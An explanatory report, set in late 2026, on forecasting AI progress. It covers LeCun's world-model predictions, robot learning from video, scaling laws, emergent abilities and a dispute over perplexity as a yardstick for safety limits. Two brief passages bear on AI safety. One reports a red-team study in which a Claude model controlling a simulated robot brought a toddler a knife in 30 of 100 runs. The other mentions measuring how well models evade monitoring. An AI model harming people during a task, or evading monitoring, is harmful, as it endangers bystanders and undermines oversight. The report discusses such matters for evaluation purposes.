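LeCun contrasts this with an agent built on a language model, which he thinks goes straight from a situation to an action without predicting the action's consequences. At Brown, he called that "a very bad way to produce an action".

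### The predictions and their deadlines

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a complete design for a thinking machine with a world model at its centre, but gave no date. He has been more specific about when language models will go out of use, both at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 and at an MIT symposium later that year. Tech Brew (2025) cites the *Wall Street Journal* for the MIT remark. The April 2026 statement below comes from Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

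| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | Wrong |
| June 2022 | LeCun | A design built around a world model is "a path towards intelligent machines" | Untestable: no date |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | Scaling up video generators is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world" | Untestable: no date or test |
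| January 2025 | LeCun | Within five years "nobody in their right mind" will use language models as the central component of an AI system | Due January 2030 |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | World models are "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) | Untestable: no date or test |
| Late 2025 | LeCun | World models will be "the dominant model for AI architectures" within three to five years | Due between late 2028 and late 2030 |
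| April 2026 | LeCun | Within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence" | Due April 2031 |

LeCun made the 2022 claim on a podcast, arguing that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. He may have been right about the texts, but by 2023 chatbots trained mainly on text answered the question correctly, so they had either found the fact somewhere or inferred it. The claim failed as a prediction about what such a model can know, but this doesn't show whether the model could push a table.

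The two forecasts that language models will go out of use could be declared correct on a technicality. In late 2025 LeCun specified language models "of the type that we have today", and by 2030 the leading systems will certainly differ from today's in some way. A fair test would be whether the main network in the most widely used AI systems still learns chiefly by predicting tokens. If it does, LeCun will have been wrong, even if those systems were also trained on a great deal of video. If it learns by predicting abstract encodings, he will have been right both that language models would fall out of use and about what would replace them. If it is a video generator, he will have been right about the decline of language models but wrong about their replacement.

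In April 2026 he predicted that no method, including his own, would produce human-level AI before April 2031. The prediction can't be confirmed until then, but it could be proved wrong sooner. Others have made much bolder claims based on his ideas. According to 蒋, Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, expects world models to solve the central problem of robotics completely, though he gave no date. Hafner thinks the remaining work is mostly a matter of data, computing power and scale.

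Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October 2026 that a breakthrough in physical AI might come within one to three years (钛媒体, *世界模型变天了*). He named no test or method, and predictions about robots have been wrong before. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues recall in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026) that a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and that a South Korean minister expected a robot in every household by 2020.

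### Robots that learned from video

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier model that learns by imitating demonstrations. The success rates below are averages over the two laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
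| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot video, but the tasks were short. For the last two tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the final one, so the model did not have to infer that picking up comes before putting down. The planner was also sensitive to the camera's position.

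LeCun's side can cite the same study as evidence on speed. Planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place tasks.

That advantage did not last. In November 2026 Nvidia released GR00T 2, a robot model that starts from Cosmos and learns to predict future video frames and the robot's actions together. 钛媒体 reports that its training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person video shot by people, 17 times the amount recorded by operating robots. On 50 tasks the robot had never practised, it succeeded 40% of the time on average, rising to 95% with five demonstrations of each task. Another model announced that month, G0.7 from the Chinese company Galaxea, uses video prediction only during training and then produces each action directly in 60 milliseconds.

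Both developers have evidence that human video improved their models. Increasing its share of the training data raised GR00T 2's completion of real tasks from 50% to 70%, and adding it raised G0.7's success at picking up and placing objects without any practice from 12% to 54%. These results support the broad claim that machines can learn physical skills by watching. They count against the narrower claim in LeCun's slides that generative models "simply do not work" on data such as video, because GR00T 2 is a generative model.

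### Do video models learn physics?

A robot might succeed by recognising familiar situations without learning physical laws. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to tell the two apart in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* They trained video generators on up to three million clips of a flat, simulated world in which balls moved steadily, collided or flew in a curve. A program made the clips, so the researchers knew exactly where each ball should go.

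For speeds and sizes within the range of the training clips, the generators were almost perfect. Outside that range their errors were at least ten times as large, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this. The training clips also left out the middle speeds. When a ball started at one of the missing speeds, the generator tended to shift its speed towards that of the slow or fast balls in the training clips. A system that had learned the law of steady motion would have kept the ball's speed constant.

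Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When Kang and colleagues raised the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%. This matters because most everyday scenes combine familiar things. The generators were also small and trained only on a toy world, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained on much of the internet's video might learn.

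Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, DeepMind's Veo 3, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it a picture and a written instruction and examined the video it produced. It could trace the outlines of objects, clean up blurred pictures and move a marker through a maze, though nobody had trained it for these tasks. On small mazes it found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for the previous version.

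Wiedemer and colleagues compare this to the moment when language models stopped needing a separate version for every task. Their work is the best evidence that a video generator can reach level two. But the maze score counts the best of ten videos, so somebody has to pick out the right one. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite each request, and that model might do some of the reasoning. The researchers checked this by giving several of the tasks to a language model alone, which could not solve them reliably from the picture.

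Tests of JEPA have had similarly mixed results. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier V-JEPA model on pairs of videos in which one video showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They counted the model as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. It got 98% right on a standard set called IntPhys, which LeCun cites in his slides as evidence of "some level of common sense". On two other sets it got 66% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Meta then published a harder set with more realistic scenes, on which V-JEPA 2 and its rivals scored not far above guessing and people were almost perfect.

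Accurate prediction is weak evidence of a good world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The networks nearly always gave legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these turns, it contained streets that could not exist. With 1% of streets closed, the share of valid routes from one of the networks fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

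In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. The network predicted the orbits very accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, the formula that best fitted its answers was not Newton's law of gravity and changed with the sample of solar systems. LeCun's supporters often cite the taxi study against language models, but both experiments give reason for caution about any system that learns by prediction, including JEPA, because a low error on *L* does not show that the encodings contain the laws of motion.

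The newest broad comparison supports the same conclusion. On 24 November 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ranked 16 leading world models. According to 钛媒体, the best, a video generator called Kling 4.0, scored 53.32, and the open models averaged 30.3. The academy found weaknesses in spatial reasoning, physical laws, and cause and effect.

### What text leaves out

LeCun's case against language models rests partly on a calculation. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about one byte per second each:

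16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So the child has taken in slightly more data by sight alone. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye receives in one second repeats the second before, whereas text summarizes what people found worth recording. Children born blind also develop common sense, from far less data.

A better argument is that some knowledge never gets into text. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* points out that two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Carnegie Mellon roboticist Martin Hebert says that picking up a coffee mug involves the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them, which he considers much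 more complex than predicting the next word.

At Brown, LeCun called systems that manipulate language "completely helpless" in the physical world, which was already an exaggeration. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, had operated a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed the year before. The model still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely, and a separate ready-made program controlled the dog's legs.

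The gap has narrowed quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot-control benchmarks into one index. Its measure of relative ability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Playground attributes this to two general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Language models now rank first and second in the index, ahead of every system designed for robots. On *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks with unfamiliar instructions, Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time in simulation, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

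These models learn from images as well as text, so they don't refute LeCun's claim that text alone is not enough. They do suggest that adding images and further training to a language model can give a machine a good deal of physical skill without a JEPA-style predictor. LeCun would have to explain why this approach would achieve less than his own.

One possible explanation is that the models still don't understand where they are. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had five Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models behaved well when they read a description of the situation, but often misread their surroundings when they had to steer the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use, but LeCun would predict this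 contrast between reading about a room and acting in one. Playground also notes that language models are slow at controlling robots and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

LeCun told Manyika that he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before prediction succeeded in text, because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He had not expected self-supervised learning to succeed mainly in language, and video turned out to be much harder. He was wrong about which kind of data would work first, but this is not evidence that video will never work, and GR00T 2 suggests that it is starting to.

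### A billion dollars and an elastic term

*Right Once Drift Wrong*, a newsletter for investors, calls AMI Labs' $1.03 billion raise the largest seed round in European history. World Labs had raised $1 billion a few weeks earlier, and neither company had a mature product. The largest systems in LeCun's April slides, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, date from his years at Meta, so investors were paying for his record and his argument more than for anything AMI had built.

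Investors' money has attracted imitators. 张 (2026) reports in *世界是个什么模型？* that about 100 Chinese companies say they are working on world models, but a partner at a leading venture-capital firm told 张 that at most three to five start-ups pretrain one. Others have kept their old product, such as software for making 3D scenes, and changed only what they call their field when pitching to investors. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, had warned that every company would adopt the label, and he has been largely right.

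Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term "world model" has no single agreed definition. According to 蒋, she worries that people use it for whatever today's AI lacks compared with general intelligence. If the term means that, the prediction that general AI will need a world model can't be false. Li and LeCun also complain about the term, but each defines it in a way that fits the systems their own company is building.

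Mitchell's objection applies directly to scoring. If the leading system of 2030 is a language model that has also trained on video, both camps could claim to have been right. A forecast can be proved wrong only if it specifies the kind of world model, as LeCun does when he insists on abstract prediction.

Secrecy also makes these predictions harder to check. In September 2026, TechCrunch ran a story headlined "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets". Without published methods and failure rates, outsiders have to judge from demonstrations, which show the attempts that worked. LeCun himself told Manyika that an unpublished advance isn't research, "because you can fool yourself".

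### The early signals in December 2026

JEPA and the video-generating models need separate columns, because the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

| Early signal | JEPA | Video generators and robot models built on them |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the authors chose | Present: V-JEPA 2 set a record for anticipating people's next action in kitchen videos | Present: World Labs reports that Atlas beats specialised systems at reconstructing scenes |
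| Gain on tasks not used in development | Present: V-JEPA 2 moved objects in two laboratories that had supplied no data | Present: Veo 3 traced outlines and solved mazes |
| Fewer labelled examples needed | Present: under 62 hours of robot video | Present: GR00T 2 reached 95% with five demonstrations per task |
| Steady improvement with scale | Present but weak: more data, a larger model, longer training and sharper video together added about four points to V-JEPA 2's average accuracy | Mixed: World Labs reports steady gains from computation, but scale did not help Kang and colleagues' generators outside their training range |
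| New tasks done without further training | Present but narrow: short movements towards a photograph of the goal | Present: GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 unfamiliar tasks |
| Performance on tests built to defeat shortcuts | Mostly absent: 98% on IntPhys, but not far above guessing on the harder set | Mostly absent: balls drifted towards familiar speeds, and the best of 16 models scored 53.32 in Beijing |
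| Enthusiasm and money | Present: AMI Labs' $1.03 billion | Present: World Labs' $1 billion and about 100 self-described world-model companies in China |

Like CLIP and GPT-3, the video generators can do new tasks without further training. JEPA's version of this ability is much narrower. V-JEPA 2's planner accepts instructions only as photographs, so a user who wants a table cleared must first have a photograph of that table already cleared.

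## Predicting task performance from measurements of pretraining

All five methods, including word2vec, improved with scale to some degree, so improvement alone could not have shown anyone in 2020 that GPT-3 would lead further than the rest. Language models stand out because their improvement follows a formula that researchers can use to forecast how well a larger model will predict text before they train it. Forecasting which tasks the model will be able to do is much harder, and post-training makes it harder still.

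### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When they had enough data and chose the best model size for each budget, the results fitted this formula:

*L* = (*C₀*/*C*)ᵅ

- *L* is the loss, the same average of −log *p* per token that GPT-3's training reduced, here measured on a test text.
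- *C* is the computation spent on training.
- *C₀* is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results.
- α is a second fitted constant, which sets how fast the loss falls. Its value was about 0.050.

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89. A loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.78, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 1.59. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of computation, but it can't hold forever, because with enough computation the formula gives a loss near zero, and nobody can predict every word that somebody else will write. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must eventually flatten.

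Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used over 400 models to fit a formula that includes a floor and separates model size from data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- *N* is the number of weights. *A* and α set how much loss the model's limited size adds.
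- *D* is the number of training tokens. *B* and β set how much loss the limited text adds.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the model they built to test this conclusion. It uses the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

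| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, *N* | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor, *E* | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Added by limited size, *A*/*N*ᵅ | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Added by limited text, *B*/*D*ᵝ | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Loss, *L* | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

The loss falls by less than 3%, though the part above the floor shrinks by a third. The loss would have fallen by 11% under the 2020 formula.

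The forecast of loss is also less exact than four decimal places suggest. With Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants, the formula gives 1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.854 after the tenfold increase. The two sets of constants come from overlapping data, yet their predictions for Chinchilla differ by as much as the tenfold increase changes the predicted loss. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and the original team confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the published margins of error implausibly narrow, since margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original data well, but its forecasts get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted models and the target grows.

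The scaling law's practical advice held up better than its constants. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that an earlier model, Gopher, would have done better if it had been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla, the model they trained to test this, used the same amount of computation as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tasks. Its score of 67.5% on the MMLU exam surprised Steinhardt's forecasters in 2022. The scaling law had correctly identified the better way to use that computation, but nobody could have used it to predict the exam score.

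### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden jump

Three steps separate the loss from a typical test score. Suppose a task requires an answer ten tokens long, such as a large sum.

1. If the model's loss on each token of the right answer is *L*, it gives each of those tokens a probability of *p* = *e*⁻ᴸ.
2. An exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, that happens with probability *p*¹⁰.
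3. The test has a limited number of questions, so a small chance of success usually appears as a score of zero.

Now suppose that each tenfold increase in computation raises *p* by ten percentage points. These figures are invented:

| Relative computation | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
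| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model has a 91% chance of getting nothing right, and the next has a 55% chance. A chart of test scores would show two or three models that apparently can't do the task, followed by a steep climb, while the same models would form a straight line on a chart of wrong tokens.

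Real errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong at once, and this clustering makes completely correct answers more common than *p*¹⁰ implies, though the general shape of the relationship stays the same.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the jumps a subject of research. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and it listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

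Some techniques for using models also helped only above a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results only above roughly 100 billion weights. Wei and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks but improved one with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got this benefit in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold was not fixed.

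In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method creates most of these jumps, much as in the ten-token example. They supported this in four ways:

- They had models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly.
- With many more test questions, even the smaller models turned out to get some answers right.
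- Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods. One was exact match. The other was multiple choice, which gives full credit or none.
- They produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks simply by choosing a harsh scoring method.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer was improving in models whose scores were still at chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long string exactly right.

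A later study, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), supports that doubt. It scored models on MMLU and a Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the right answer and by the Brier score, both of which give partial credit. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved.

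The 2023 paper makes it much less likely that something sudden happens inside models when they learn arithmetic. Forecasters still have to predict the scores that jump, because a bookkeeper needs every digit of a total to be right. But the paper does suggest a better way to predict them. A researcher who had measured the first three rows of the invented table could extend the trend in *p* to 90% and calculate that about a third of the answers would be right. This requires measurements on the task itself, because the loss on general text averages over millions of tokens that have nothing to do with arithmetic.

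### Why the wrong options matter

Multiple-choice tests have a further difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model is marked right only if it gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one, so the probability of the right option alone doesn't determine the score. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options is marked right if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6.

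A larger model can get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, even when its loss on the right answer is lower. Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia. The smaller one spreads its probability over many kinds of words and gives "Canberra" 0.02 and "Sydney" 0.01. The larger one has learned that the answer is a famous Australian city and gives "Canberra" 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.4. The loss on "Canberra" falls from 3.9 to 1.2, but the larger model answers "Sydney".

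Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects the correlation between training computation and performance on individual questions, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the right answer. The share fell to about 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

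The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper, which Schaeffer and Koyejo had also worked on, since a smoother scoring method is not always more predictable. The effects do not cancel out over a large test, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another may change nothing on one question and flip the answer on the next. A forecaster could in principle fit a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right one.

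### Forecasts and their errors

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a task score before it finished training GPT-4. According to its technical report, the company used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots the forecast for one group. That forecast was very close, but the report gives no error figure. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

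In the 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen tested such forecasts more systematically by extrapolating scores on BIG-Bench tasks over a tenfold increase in computation. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because different tasks improve at different scales, which smooths the average. Similarly, in GPT-3's 2020 results, the average rose steadily while the curves for some tasks looked flat.

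In May 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to predict task performance with roughly half the error of two older methods. Patel, Reddy and colleagues gave models worked solutions written by stronger models, without removing the wrong ones, and recorded how well the models predicted each successive token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the next step when it sees the previous ones. One of their 80 measures is how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses, with extra weight on common tokens.

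They tested this on a single training run of a model with seven billion weights. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted the scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into the run. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | From the new measures | From loss on general text | From computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
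| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage comes largely from avoiding large errors. With one model and one final score per benchmark, some of that advantage could also be luck. None of the ten benchmarks involves hard reasoning, and Patel and colleagues did not test forecasts of scores on harder problems.

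They did test how well their measures could rank 18 models from six families on harder problems, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The predicted order had a correlation of 0.36 with the actual order when they used loss on general text, and 0.81 when they used a combination of the new measures. But they needed some of the models' scores on other hard tests to find that combination.

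All these forecasts except the ranking concern pretrained models or changes of scale. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, and *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined whether the effects of post-training can be predicted. Duan collected 18 versions of two small math language models that various groups had trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning, and asked which of the competition problems that the original model rarely solved would show the most improvement.

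Independent training runs largely agreed on this, so there was something to predict. Duan then calculated how much of it the signals available beforehand could explain:

explained share = ρ²/*R*

Here ρ is the correlation between the signal and the average gain on each problem. *R* is the reliability of that average, estimated from the agreement between runs, and it limits how well any signal can predict the gain. For the first model, the best signal was how often a larger model solved the problem. Its correlation was 0.52 and *R* was about 0.90, so the share was about 0.52²/0.90 = 0.30. For the second model, the share was 0.24. Combining all the signals did not improve the predictions. The probability that the original model gave to a correct solution, the signal closest to pretraining loss, was a weaker predictor on its own.

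The same signals explained more than half of the variation in final accuracy. A model's final accuracy is easier to predict than its gain from post-training, because the model already has much of its final ability before post-training begins. The best predictor of a new run's gains was an earlier run on the same model by somebody else. But gains on one model had a correlation of only 0.25 with gains on the other. These results come from two models with 1.5 billion weights each and from one kind of problem, so the shares of variation explained could be quite different for large systems.

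### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is *e*ᴸ, where L is the loss. Chinchilla's calculated loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Ten times the computation would reduce the perplexity to 6.8.

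Pachocki argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they could help competitors. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted companies to have safeguards before each increase in capability.

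The reply came from Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not register anything that reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these examples:

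| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were trained without the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that produced o1 and o3. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss is more capable, as Pachocki would expect. But o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o and scores 15.5 points higher, a larger gap than the 10 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Someone tracking only loss in 2024 would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

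Kaplan also objected to a limit based on loss because developers could shift their measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test, and because a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The losses in the table can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable.

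The two sides disagree less than this suggests. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. But Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone to forecast what finished systems can do.

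### Why the forecasts don't carry over to an untried method

A developer who has trained models of several sizes with the same pretraining method can forecast a larger model's loss to within a few per cent, and its average score on many tasks to within several points. The forecast depends on keeping nearly everything else the same. Kaplan and colleagues warned that constants such as *C₀* have no fundamental meaning because they change with the vocabulary and tokenization.

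The losses of different pretraining methods measure different things. A contrastive network that guesses at random among three pictures has a loss of log 3, or 1.1. If it guesses at random among MoCo's 65,537 candidates, its loss is 11.1, though it has learned just as little. A JEPA that has collapsed, and gives every video the same vector, can have a loss of zero. So a world model isn't better at any task just because its loss is lower than a language model's.

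Predicting task performance from loss is harder still. Researchers can fit the relationship between the two only with models that already do the task to some extent, and an untried method has no such models. In the past they often relied on convenient substitutes, such as word-similarity tests for embeddings and linear probes for image networks, but both predicted performance on real tasks poorly. If gains from post-training transfer as weakly between two small language models as Duan found, there is little reason to expect the curve for language models to fit a system that learns from video.

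Kaplan and colleagues published their formula in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. A reader could have used it to estimate GPT-3's loss quite well. The reader could also have fitted an equally smooth curve to BERT's error at filling gaps and extended it a thousandfold. But the reader could not have learned from these curves that GPT-3's pretraining method would lead to models that can do new tasks from a prompt, while BERT's would still need a fine-tuned copy of the model for each task.

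## Using the record to forecast from a new claim

One of the seven early signals suggested in 2020 that GPT-3 would generalize further than BERT, which the loss curves did not. Whether a forecaster can use that signal on a new claim depends on what it showed for the other methods.

### Which signals separated the methods

The table collects the marks from the earlier sections. Contrastive learning has two columns because CLIP and the image-only methods reached different levels. World models also have two, and nobody knows their results yet. Every mark is based only on evidence available by the date in the heading.

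| Early signal | word2vec, May 2015 | BERT, end of 2018 | GPT-3, August 2020 | Image-only contrastive, March 2021 | CLIP, March 2021 | JEPA, December 2026 | Video generators, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the authors chose | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Gain on tasks not used in development | Present | Present | Present | Present | Not tested | Present | Present |
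| Fewer labelled examples needed | Not tested | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Steady improvement with scale | Present | Present | Present | Weak | Present | Weak | Mixed |
| New tasks done without further training | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Present, narrow | Present, narrow | Present |
| Performance on tests built to defeat shortcuts | Not tested | Absent | Weak | Not tested | Present | Mostly absent | Mostly absent |
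| Enthusiasm and money | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| **Level of generality reached** | Below one | One | Two; its successors are well beyond | One | Two, for choosing among descriptions | Open | Open |

The ability to do new tasks without further training is the only signal that matches the level reached by all five methods with known results. GPT-3 and CLIP had it from the start and reached level two, while word2vec, BERT and the image-only networks lacked it and stayed below that level. The breadth of the early successes also matched the breadth seen later. In 2021 CLIP could only choose among descriptions, and by itself that is still all it can do.

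This signal is somewhat circular, because level two means doing new tasks without further training, so the signal is a small sample of the predicted ability. It was still informative in 2020, when GPT-3's successes were as trivial as removing symbols from words and nobody knew whether anything more useful would follow.

To some degree, all seven methods in the table set a record on a chosen benchmark, improved with scale and attracted enthusiasm. Wherever anyone had tested for it, they also needed fewer labels and did better on new tasks. An announcement that features a record score, improvement with scale and a large investment therefore doesn't help a reader tell whether a new method will turn out like GPT-3 or like word2vec. These signals may still separate famous methods from forgotten ones, since a method without them would probably not have become famous enough to be in the table.

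### How fragile the comparison is

Four of the marks could reasonably have been different:

- Word2vec solved analogies without any training on analogies. If that counts as a narrow new task, the signal was present for three methods, and one of them never became more than a component.
- CLIP's new tasks are all classification. If that is only level one, the signal was right about GPT-3 and wrong about CLIP.
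- GPT-3's mark for shortcut tests rests on its poor result on ANLI. If "weak" becomes "absent", the most general method of the five failed the shortcut tests, and those tests no longer separate anything.
- The image-only networks gained very little from extra pictures. Calling that "absent" would not make improvement with scale a useful signal, because word2vec and BERT had it too.

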